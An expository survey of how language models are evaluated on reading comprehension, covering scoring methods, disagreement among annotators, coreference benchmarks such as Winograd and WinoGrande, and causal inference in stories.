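The oldest way to score a multiple-choice item is to compare the probabilities of the options. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the tester can calculate how likely each option is to follow the passage and question, and count the most likely one as the model's answer. An option's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer options tend to lose. To compensate, testers often divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length. The more common method today is to list the options with letters in the prompt and record the letter the model gives. The order of the options can affect which one it picks.

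Neither reading off the letter a model chooses nor comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options shows whether it could have produced the answer itself. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult maths problems, for which a program can check a written answer exactly. They measured how well each method's scores agreed with the program's, using Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was only 0.26 for reading off a letter. Most of the mismatches were problems on which the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer when it had no options. Agreement was 0.07 for comparing option probabilities, so that method's scores were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem.

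Written answers need a different method. The traditional one is word overlap, and ROUGE-L, which FairytaleQA and NarrativeQA both use, is a typical example. Let *L* be the length of the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If the answer has *m* words and the reference has *n*, then:

- precision: *P* = *L* / *m*
- recall: *R* = *L* / *n*
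- ROUGE-L = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the question is why Mara put the plate back, and the reference answer is "her guest never came". The correct answer "because nobody turned up for dinner" shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. The wrong answer "her guest came" shares three words with it, so *P* is 1, *R* is 0.75 and the score is 0.86.

BERTScore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It pairs each word of the answer with the most similar word of the reference, and vice versa, and averages the similarities. BERTScore can therefore partly match "nobody" with "never", but a single missing negation may still barely lower the score. Huang and colleagues found an early example of how insensitive BERTScore can be when they asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, to answer Cosmos QA questions. Three workers judged its answers to 200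 of the questions. Training GPT-2 further on the dataset raised the share of answers that all three workers accepted from 11% to 29%, but BERTScore only rose from 41.9 to 44.5.

The newest method is to use another language model as a judge. The judge usually receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Its instructions can be strict or lenient. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) uses one prompt of each kind on NarrativeQA, and records a partial match when only the lenient prompt finds any agreement.

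Bonomo and colleagues tested these scoring methods against human judgement. They had seven models read the books and answer 500 questions from their cleaned-up dataset, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each scoring method's ranking of the models matched the ranking from the human ratings. τ is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In one condition, they also gave the judges a summary of the book.

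| Scoring method | τ with reference answers only | τ with book summary added |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.07 | – |
| METEOR (word overlap that allows synonyms) | 0.44 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 as judge | 0.45 | 0.69 |

ROUGE-L agreed with people about which of two models was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for grading, agreed about 84% of the time when it had the summary. All of these figures are rough because there were only seven models to rank. The 95% confidence interval for Prometheus 2 runs from 0.33 to 0.98 and overlaps with METEOR's, so the table doesn't show which judge is best.

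Scoring by word overlap, as ROUGE-L does, helps explain why newer models can score badly on NarrativeQA. On the original test set, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reading whole books, had a ROUGE-L of 20.8, well below the 36.3 that a much cruder program got from the summaries in 2017. On the cleaned-up set, it came sixth of seven models on ROUGE-L but first when Prometheus 2 scored the answers. Haiku probably worded its answers less like the references than the smaller models did, which lowered its ROUGE-L score.

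### Guessing and luck

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction *c* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. Solving for *c* gives the usual correction for guessing:

*c* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% on questions with four options becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47. The correction makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. For example, the best models' scores on Story Cloze (58.5%, two options) and Cosmos QA (68.4%, four options) are only about ten points apart, but the corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.58.

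The formula that corrects for guessing assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or has no idea. But a model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, and a tempting wrong option can push a model below chance. Some items also contain clues in the options. BERT got 40.3% on Cosmos QA without seeing the passage or the question. The corrected score is therefore a rough estimate of how much a model knows.

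The number of questions also limits how precise a score can be. If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the margin is 3.5 points, so the true figure is plausibly between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. MRCEval's 24 relation questions have a margin of about 20 points. Results on questions about the same passage tend to be correlated, which makes the real margin wider than the formula gives. But two models that answer the same questions can be compared question by question, which can reveal smaller differences than comparing their separate margins would.

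### When readers disagree about the answer

Scoring calculations don't help if the answer key is wrong or incomplete. In one Cosmos QA passage, a nurse with no family or friends to help with childcare finds a daycare center. The question asks what would have happened if she hadn't found one, and the keyed answer is that she would have looked for a babysitter. Huang and colleagues' model chose leaving the baby at home alone, which the researchers attributed to a lack of common sense. A third option, taking the baby to work, is also somewhat plausible for a single parent with no help.

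People often disagree about the right answer even when the data is collected more carefully. Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings and when they gave raters more context. If the disagreements were only careless mistakes, more ratings should have produced a clearer majority. The researchers also found that the uncertainty in the models of the time did not resemble the disagreement among people.

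*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists ten reasons people disagree, in three groups: the sentence is unclear, the instructions are unclear, or the annotators behave differently. The first group includes inferences that are likely but not certain, like most of those about Mara. The second group probably covers the two volunteers who treated QuAIL's world-knowledge questions as unanswerable, since they and the question writers seem to have had different ideas about how much guessing was allowed.

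Test makers deal with disagreement in several ways. Mostafazadeh and colleagues discarded the items that people disagreed about, which makes the answers clear but limits the test to inferences everybody finds obvious. Others avoid open-ended questions. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, uses a model to write the questions, with instructions to make them "highly objective and specific" and lead to a unique answer. Such a rule would exclude the question of what Mara's story is about. A third approach is to collect more reference answers, but the list may never be complete. Huang and colleagues found that about 84% of the GPT-2 answers that people had accepted meant the same as the answer in the key. A judge that only compared answers with the key would therefore have marked up to 16% of the acceptable answers wrong.

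The fourth approach, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommended, is to score the model against the whole distribution of human answers rather than a single answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) applies this approach to 4,645 items from existing datasets, with 100 human judgements for each. The models of the time were nearly perfect on the items that people agreed about and barely better than guessing on the items where people disagreed most. They also predicted the distribution of human answers poorly.

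A common way of measuring the difference between two distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* is the distribution of human answers, *q* the probabilities the model assigns, and *m* the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's distribution of answers and the readers' is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose that 85 of 100 readers say it follows from Mara's story that she was expecting a guest, and the other 15, who perhaps think she is a widow, say the story neither implies nor contradicts this. A model that assigns 85% and 15% to those two answers has a divergence of 0. A model that assigns 100% to the majority answer has a divergence of 0.08, and one that assigns 100% to the minority answer has a divergence of 0.68. Ordinary accuracy would score the first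 two models as equally right and the third as wrong, even though 15 readers agree with it.

Scoring against a distribution is expensive because it takes a hundred judgements per item, and some of those will be mistakes instead of considered opinions. It also needs a fixed list of answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions much better than questions with written answers. Sometimes the goal is instead to judge whether the text supports an answer, regardless of how many people agree with it, as when a teacher marks a pupil's interpretation.

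### How far to trust a model as judge

Judges do best when a question has one right answer and they can see it. In Chandak and colleagues' maths test, the model DeepSeek v3 agreed almost perfectly with the checking program when it had the reference answer (π = 0.98), but much less when it had to judge answers without it (0.72). On two harder sets of mostly scientific and professional questions, judges with a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as those graders agreed with each other. Without a reference answer, the stronger judges erred mainly by accepting wrong answers.

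However, the researchers had first removed every question that had more than one right answer or that made no sense without its answer options, which was more than half of them. They say their results don't apply to questions with several right answers. They also did not test whether the judge would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once. If the judge only checks whether the response contains the reference answer, a model could write "She is hurt, or angry, or perhaps relieved" about Mara and be marked correct if any one of the three matched.

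Short factual answers about novels seem to be nearly as easy to judge. Wang and colleagues had two people and GPT-4 grade 800 written answers to their questions and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Judgements of how good a piece of narrative is are much less consistent. Hossain and colleagues had two annotators with research experience in AI rate 300 of the models' gap-fillings on five qualities, and compared their ratings with those of GPT-4.1 mini:

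| Quality | Agreement between the two people (κ) | GPT-4.1 mini and first person (ρ) | GPT-4.1 mini and second person (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness to the context | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Coherence with the text on both sides | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Narrative consistency | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The two people agreed least on narrative consistency, meaning whether the new text fits the story's timeline, characters, tone and causes, but the judge's ratings matched theirs about as well on consistency as on the other qualities. Hossain and colleagues suggest that consistency depends on a deeper interpretation of the whole story, which leaves more room for people to differ. They also conclude that the judge is nearly as reliable as a second person. The numbers don't fully support this, because κ measures whether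 two raters give the same score, while Spearman's ρ measures only whether they put the items in a similar order. A judge that gave every text one point too many could still have a perfect ρ.

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares people and models using the same statistic. Three people rated 200 retold stories on four qualities, such as logic and completeness. Each person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two, while those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.44 with the median of all three. The median of three people's ratings varies slightly less than the median of two, so the comparison probably favors Gemini a little. Two smaller models that specialize in grading reached 0.25 and 0.30. Gemini therefore did about as well as a person, but the people did not agree with each other very well.

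Model judges are safer for comparing models than for marking individual answers. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), model ratings correlate strongly with human ones when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on single stories. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels out many of a judge's random errors, but not errors that always go in the same direction, such as a preference for long answers. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't remove those either. In *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), the judge marks every answer about stories five times and its verdicts mostly agree, but this doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

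### The same questions with and without options

Wang and colleagues gave five models the same questions about novels in both formats, first with four options and then without any. They had GPT-4 write the distractors, and rewrote by hand those that were too close to the right answer. The third column applies the correction for guessing to their results:

| Model | Four options | Four options, corrected for guessing | Written answer |
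|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 71.1% | 61.5% | 53.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8% | 55.8% | 46.0% |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | 49.2% | 32.2% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | 43.5% | 24.7% | 30.9% |

Every model scored 13 to 25 points lower without answer options. For the two weakest models, lucky guesses can account for the whole difference. The three stronger ones still lose 8 to 16 points after a correction for guessing, so the options must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by reminding them of a detail or letting them rule out bad answers. The format also affects the ranking. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are practically tied with options, but Claude 3 Sonnet is almost seven points ahead without them.

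Chandak and colleagues saw a similar drop in newer models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Scores fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the ranking of the models changed.

The results are mixed. In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy wrote 56 short stories in two versions each, with the same closing remark sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. They asked closed questions, such as yes or no, and open ones, such as what the speaker meant. GPT-4 got 84.8% of the closed questions right and 89.3% of the open ones. The researchers think that a closed question pushes the model toward the literal meaning. They may be right, but the difference is between 190 and 200 right answers out of 224, which is small enough to be luck.

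## Can models work out what a word refers to?

In Mara's story, "it" in "she let it ring" refers to the phone. Grammar would also allow the cupboard or the plate, but neither of those rings. Noun phrases can also refer back, so if the next sentence began "The disappointed cook went to bed", most readers would take the cook to be Mara. Expressions that refer to the same person or thing corefer, and the task of finding them is called coreference resolution.

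"The candles" is instead a bridging reference. Nothing earlier in the story refers to candles, but readers connect them to the table Mara set because they know that people light candles for a special dinner. Almost all the tests below concern coreference, so they provide little evidence about whether models understand bridging references.

### A pronoun that grammar cannot settle

Many pronouns take little inference. According to Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis, Hobbs showed in 1978 that simple rules, such as preferring a candidate that is close by in the sentence structure, resolve a large share of them. To test inference, researchers need pronouns that such rules cannot resolve. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an early example in 1972, and in 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern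 turned the idea into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. The best-known item is:

> The trophy did not fit into the suitcase because it was too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. If "small" becomes "large", "it" refers to the trophy. The sentences are otherwise identical, so any rule that ignores the last word gives the same answer for both and is right only once. To get both right, a reader has to know that an object only fits into a container bigger than itself, and use that to work out which of the two is too small or too large.

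Experts wrote 273 items like this by hand. The items had to be easy for people, and the changed word could not be more closely associated with one candidate than the other. Searching the web for words that often occur together was also not supposed to help.

By 2019, language models were scoring over 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) summarizes why researchers doubted that these scores showed common sense. Some items contained word associations that favoured one answer. Models did worse when researchers swapped the two candidates, changed the tense or the characters' gender, or replaced a word with a synonym. Many items had also leaked onto the web, and one large collection of training text contained 58% of them.

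WinoGrande, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2019, was meant to be harder to exploit. Crowd workers wrote its roughly 44,000 items, and an algorithm reduced the word patterns that a program could use as shortcuts. A blank replaces the pronoun, and not every item has a twin. In one item, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, "so _ had less time to get ready for school". People scored 94%, and the best model at the time scored 79.1%. OpenAI later reported 87.5% for GPT-4.

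### Rewording the sentence

Researchers often score WinoGrande by comparing probabilities. They put each option in the blank and calculate how probable the model makes the rest of the sentence. If *B* is the text before the blank, *o* is the option and *w*₁ to *wₙ* are the words after it, then:

score(*o*) = Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *B*, *o*, *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)

In the Robert and Samuel example, the test compares how probable "had less time to get ready for school" is after "so Robert" and after "so Samuel".

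Researchers usually use WinoGrande's validation set, which has public answers. Gevers and colleagues reworded its 1,267 items so that the blank came last, which let them compare the probabilities of the options themselves. The example could become "so the one with less time to get ready for school was _". Five language models drafted the paraphrases. The team chose the best draft of each, corrected 433 by hand, and removed 82 items that were ungrammatical or broke the rules for Winograd schemas.

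They tested ten models: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and three of Llama 2 and four of OPT, both from Meta. All ten did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points. The researchers also sorted the items by the kind of common sense they require. The results for the best model in each family were:

| Kind of common sense | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 9B | OPT 66B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 77% → 73% | 74% → 68% | 73% → 61% |
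| Social | 79% → 68% | 73% → 67% | 66% → 55% |
| Numerical | 79% → 69% | 75% → 62% | 68% → 57% |
| Spatial | 75% → 70% | 78% → 69% | 67% → 61% |
| Temporal | 79% → 74% | 74% → 71% | 66% → 57% |
| All items | 78% → 70% | 74% → 68% | 69% → 58% |

Chance level is 50%, so the falls are larger than they look. Corrected for guessing, Llama 2 70B's score drops from 56% to 40%.

No kind of common sense was hardest for every model. The differences between the rows are also unreliable, because the last three kinds have far fewer items and GPT-4o assigned the labels. On a sample of 100 items, its labels agreed with manual ones with a kappa of 0.64. The researchers had planned a sixth label, causal, but dropped it because resolving these pronouns always involves working out why something happened, so the label fitted every item.

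Gevers and colleagues conclude that models rely on quirks of the original sentences instead of reasoning, and that WinoGrande scores overestimate their ability. Memorized items explained little of the fall in scores. But the researchers had changed both the wording and the scoring. The original method compares the same words after two different names, so differences in how common or long the names are mostly cancel out. The new method compares the names directly, so a model might prefer "Robert" because it is a more common name. Gevers and colleagues consider their method cleaner, but agree that the change of method could explain some of the fall. Three people checked a sample of the paraphrases for grammar and the position of the blank, but did not check whether readers still found the answers obvious.

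One model's results suggest that testing conditions matter a great deal. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original sentences, lower than a smaller Gemma 2 model, although Google had reported a score of 83.7% for the 27B model on WinoGrande.

### Pronouns in ordinary text

People who use Winograd schemas as a test usually assume that they are harder than ordinary pronouns, so that a system that does well on them should do well elsewhere. Porada states the assumption formally. Let *U*(*A*, *C*) be the accuracy of system *A* on the challenge items and *U*(*A*, *D*) its accuracy on another set of pronouns. For any two systems *A* and *B*:

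if *U*(*A*, *C*) > *U*(*B*, *C*), then *U*(*A*, *D*) > *U*(*B*, *D*)

Porada tested this on eleven datasets, five of Winograd-style items and six of pronouns from existing text such as news, Wikipedia and English exams. To make the two kinds comparable, he reduced the existing text to short passages, each with a pronoun and two candidate referents, one of them correct. He then compared Llama 3.1 70B, given 32 solved examples, with Maverick, a system trained specifically to resolve coreference.

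The assumption failed. Llama did better on four of the five Winograd-style sets, while Maverick did better on ordinary text. The exception was a set that its makers had produced by altering sentences from internet forums, so it may have more in common with ordinary text. Three of the datasets show the pattern:

| System | Winograd Schema Challenge | OntoGUM (mixed genres) | PreCo (English exams) |
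|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 84% | 88% |
| Maverick | 71% | 90% | 94% |
| Both combined | 84% | 90% | 95% |

The combined system used Maverick's answer if Maverick found more than two mentions of the person or thing, and Llama's otherwise. It did at least as well as either system alone, so the two seem to have different strengths. Maverick is better with the main characters of a text, and Llama with things mentioned only once or twice.

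Porada also tried to find out why Llama did worse on ordinary text. Winograd items never depend on gender or number, so he suspected that the model was making too little use of gender and number. But adding this information to the prompt barely changed accuracy on one dataset, which was 86% without it, 87% with gender and 85% with number. The cause is still unclear.

Choosing between Robert and Samuel amounts to judging which event is more plausible, so in another experiment Porada tested directly whether models judge plausibility consistently. A model could rate "a person breathing" as highly plausible but "a dentist breathing" as much less so. He takes this as evidence that language models generalize poorly. The experiment is from 2021 and used RoBERTa, a 2019 model much smaller than current ones, so it is weak evidence about them.

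### Whole documents in many languages

A reader has to keep track of everyone and everything a document mentions, and choosing between two candidates is a small part of that. Researchers at two Czech universities run a yearly competition, or shared task, on the full problem. Each system has to find the expressions in a document that refer to something and group those that refer to the same thing.

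The official score averages three measures. The simplest, called MUC, counts links between successive mentions. If *Sᵢ* is the set of mentions of one person or thing, and the system has split it into *pᵢ* groups, then:

recall = Σ(|*Sᵢ*| − *pᵢ*) / Σ(|*Sᵢ*| − 1)

Mara's story mentions Mara three times ("Mara", "she", "she") and the phone twice ("the phone", "it"), which makes two links for Mara and one for the phone. A system that misses only the last "she" finds one link for each, so its recall is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 67%. Its precision is 100% because both links it made are right.

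The organizers added a track for language models in 2025. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report results for 17 languages, and Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, for 19:

| System | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best dedicated system (CorPipe) | 75.8 | 77.1 |
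| Best language model trained further on the task's data | 63.0 (Gemma 3 12B) | 74.3 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Best language model given only instructions or examples | 61.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.2 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Organizers' baseline system | 56.0 | 54.5 |

The gap between the dedicated systems and the best language model shrank from almost 13 points to less than 3 in a year, though the two years' figures aren't strictly comparable because the organizers added new datasets. In English, the gap had almost disappeared by 2026. Gemma scored 85.4 on a collection of novels, against 85.3 for CorPipe, and 76.9 on mixed genres, against 77.4. It also had the best scores of any system on the documents in which mentions of the same person or thing were furthest apart.

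Dedicated systems such as CorPipe and Maverick are themselves built on language models, but are trained to output links instead of text. When Porada rebuilt five such systems on the same underlying models, most of the improvement reported over the previous five years disappeared.

Models given only instructions and examples did much worse, and their scores varied widely between languages. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat CorPipe by 10 points on Ancient Hebrew but scored 39 on Turkish, where CorPipe scored 71. The only model of this kind in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored below the baseline and did especially badly on omitted pronouns, which are common in languages such as Spanish and Turkish. Haiku is the smallest model in its family, so larger models may do better with the same prompt.

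### Noticing that a reference is ambiguous

Each item in these tests has a right answer, but pronouns in real text are sometimes ambiguous. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice the ambiguity, using 1,930 sentences, about half of them ambiguous. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most people take "he" to be Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", "she" could be either woman.

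The researchers gave the sentences to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with a question such as "Who is moving?" Some prompts also mentioned, in various ways, that the answer might be ambiguous. The researchers ran two of these prompts on o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers.

| Reader and prompt | Clear sentences resolved | Ambiguous sentences noticed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
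| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved" | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, may answer "Ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to reason step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| o3, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

No prompt produced high scores in both columns, which Shore and colleagues call a trade-off between resolving references and detecting ambiguity. Prompts that mentioned doubt or ambiguity mostly made the models more cautious about every sentence, including clear ones. The researchers suspect the cause is training, which rewards confident guessing over admitting doubt, and they expect models to improve quickly if that changes.

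The models compare better with people than the table suggests. People answered on a five-point scale that included "probably Matthew". The researchers counted "probably" as correct on a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity on an ambiguous one, so people got credit for it either way. Most of the models' prompts allowed only a name or "Ambiguous". If "probably" counts as doubt in both cases, people resolve only 50.9% of the clear sentences, and their average over the two columns is 65%, against 64% for GPT-4o with its best prompt.

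The variation in answers is better evidence of a difference. On the five-point scale, people all gave the same answer to 21.6% of the clear sentences but only 9.4% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 43.5% of the clear sentences and 40.4% of the ambiguous ones, so ambiguity hardly affected its consistency. The models also did much worse on clear sentences about women than on those about men. GPT-4o got 34.9% of the sentences about women exactly right and 52.3% of those about men, while people's scores differed by less than four points.

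### Keeping track of what a text has introduced

A pronoun also needs something to refer to. "It flickered" makes sense after "Mara lit a candle" but not after "Mara didn't light a candle", because in the second case there is no candle. Linguists call the people and things a text makes available in this way discourse entities. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep track of them in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*.

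Their items use small words that determine whether an entity exists. "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" is fine, but replacing "A farmer" with "Every farmer" makes the second sentence sound wrong, because there is no particular farmer for "he" to refer to. "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" is also fine, even though its first half denies that there was a manuscript. The second half describes what happened if the first half is false, in which case there was a manuscript.

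The researchers compared the probabilities that six models gave to the better and worse versions. For "every", they also had to allow for the fact that "he" is acceptable within the same sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". They therefore measured whether splitting the sentence in two lowered the probability more for "every farmer" than for "a farmer". They had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked it to choose the more acceptable version, as they did with 104 people. The figures show how often each preferred the version that linguistic theory predicts:

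| Preferred version | Six models, by probability | GPT-4o, by choice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A farmer" over "Every farmer" | 77% | 86% | 94% |
| "John owns a donkey" over "If John owns a donkey" | 98% | 57% | 80% |
| "owned a cow" over "didn't own a cow" | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| The same, with "In fact" before the next sentence | 27% | 77% | 73% |
| "Either there was no manuscript" over "Either there was a manuscript" | 100% | 84% | 84% |
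| "There was no manuscript" over "Either there was a manuscript" | 27% | 24% | 53% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models depend on particular words, whereas people respond to the structure of the sentence. The last two rows give the strongest evidence for this. Removing "either" doesn't change the meaning of the better sentence, but it reversed the preferences of all seven models. "In fact" reversed the preferences of six models but made no real difference to the seventh, GPT-4o.

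People did not always follow the theory either. They were at chance in the last row, and after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", they accepted "He also feeds it" more readily than the theory allows, perhaps because they read the second sentence as a continuation of the "if". It would therefore be unfair to both models and people to count every departure from the theory as a failure of understanding.

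### Why the results conflict

Language models resolve references better than dedicated systems on Winograd schemas, but they did worse on ordinary documents, clearly in 2025 and narrowly in 2026. The results differ partly because the tests require different things. Winograd schemas require common sense to choose between two candidates that the test makers have already identified. In their 2025 report, Novák and colleagues say these tests reflect an overly narrow view of coreference. The full task requires finding every mention, but many of the links between mentions take little inference.

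Scores on the full task also depend on how well a system follows the annotators' conventions. In one sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, annotators of one dataset marked only "man" as the mention, while the conventions of another would include the whole phrase "a young man of large fortune from the north of England". Datasets also differ on whether a word such as "doctors" refers to the same thing in two general statements. Models given further training learn these conventions, which probably explains part of their lead over models that only see a few examples. Novák and colleagues also found a mistake in their conversion of a Latin dataset, and fixing it raised the baseline's score from 6.8 to 37 in a preliminary test.

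The wording of the question can matter even more. Shore and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on the same clear sentences with two differently worded questions. When they asked directly, for example who wanted to ask a question, it got 90.3% right. When they asked who "he" referred to, which is closer to the Winograd format, it got 39.5%, often because it answered with famous people or literary characters. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.7% to 39.4%. A low score can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the question rather than the sentence. Newer models may be less easily confused, but none of these studies tested a model released in 2026.

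## Can models infer causes and goals?

Three of the constructionists' thirteen classes of inference fill gaps in a chain of events: antecedents (why did Mara put the plate back?), consequences (what will the caller do?) and goals (what was she trying to do when she set the table?). Here is one reading of the story as a causal chain, with the inferred parts in italics:

- *Mara wants to eat with someone* → she sets the table for two
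- *the guest has not come by ten* → *she gives up on dinner* → she blows out the candles and puts one plate back
- *the guest has not come by ten* → *she is hurt or angry* → she lets the phone ring → *the caller hangs up*

For every arrow, the reader supplied the cause, the effect, or both. The chain also branches, because the guest's absence explains both the plate and the phone.

A gap in the middle of a chain should be easier to fill than one at either end, because events on both sides narrow down the answer. When Hossain and colleagues had models replace missing sentences, gaps at the start or end of a text were harder to fill than gaps in the middle, though the text's length and source mattered more. Telling the models to work out causes and effects, or to reason step by step, improved the quality of their sentences by less than 1%.

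Causal inference in reading means working out which causes a text presents, whereas in statistics it means estimating effects from measurements, such as how much a drug changes blood pressure in a trial. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* and study only causes expressed in words. But they also expect a model's answers to obey both the text and the "objective laws of causality", which can conflict in a fairy tale. If a kiss wakes a princess after a hundred years, the kiss is the cause in the story, even though this could not happen in reality.

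### Stories written from a known chain

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, generated about 2,500 stories from causal chains, so they knew the correct answers in advance. They had a model list events, linked a few of the events into a chain such as rain → plants growing, and had the model write a story that followed the chain. Team members who had not seen the chains correctly reconstructed the chain from the story in 98% of a sample of 100. The researchers then asked models, mainly GPT-4o, whether one event in a story caused another, for ten pairs of events at a time.

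GPT-4o did very well when a story mentioned causes before their effects. It did worse when the story went backwards, for example by opening with a charity fundraiser, then saying that a wine tasting had made it possible and that an art exhibition had led to the tasting. It often treated the event mentioned first as the cause. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* explains that literary theorists distinguish the *fabula*, the events in the order they happened, from the *discourse*, the way a text presents them. GPT-4o seems to have used the discourse as a guide to the fabula.

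It also fell back on general knowledge. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. Asked whether the job led to her happiness, a model should say yes, but GPT-4o was often wrong about stories like this one. To check that the problem wasn't peculiar to invented stories, Yamin and colleagues took chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims found on the web. They picked 100 stories containing a link that the model considered untypical, such as one from streambank erosion to higher prices, and 100 without. A model wrote some of the stories from the chains, and the rest consisted of real sentences from Wikipedia and other websites. The percentages of right answers were:

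| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Model writes out the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, fits general knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, conflicts with it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, fits general knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, conflicts with it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

The third failure is that accuracy fell as the number of events grew, mostly in stories that were also told in reverse order or contradicted general knowledge. Branching lowered accuracy less, and GPT-4o did only slightly worse on branching stories than on simple chains. In one branching story, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam.

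For the last column of the table, Yamin and colleagues asked the model to write out the whole causal graph, a diagram of which event causes which. They then read the answer off the graph without consulting the model again. This removed most of the errors caused by reversed order and by conflicts with general knowledge, but helped little with branching stories. The gain on reversed stories vanished when they gave the model both the story and its graph and asked the question again. They conjecture that building the graph forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut.

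Part of the gain may come from the ordering task being easier. Asking a model to arrange events in a chain implies that they are all connected, so the model only has to get the order right. A model that answers a direct question also has to decide whether there is a connection at all. It may accept each step from erosion to higher prices but not the claim that erosion causes higher prices. Some human readers would also hesitate to accept that claim. The direct scores therefore probably reflect both misreadings and reasonable doubts about remote causes.

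The researchers also marked each causal link in the stories with a phrase such as "led to", because they wanted to test reasoning without requiring common sense. Questions about neighbouring events are therefore practically literal, and questions about distant ones require only text-based inference. This makes GPT-4o's errors more striking, but its correct answers are little evidence of whether it could explain why Mara put the plate back.

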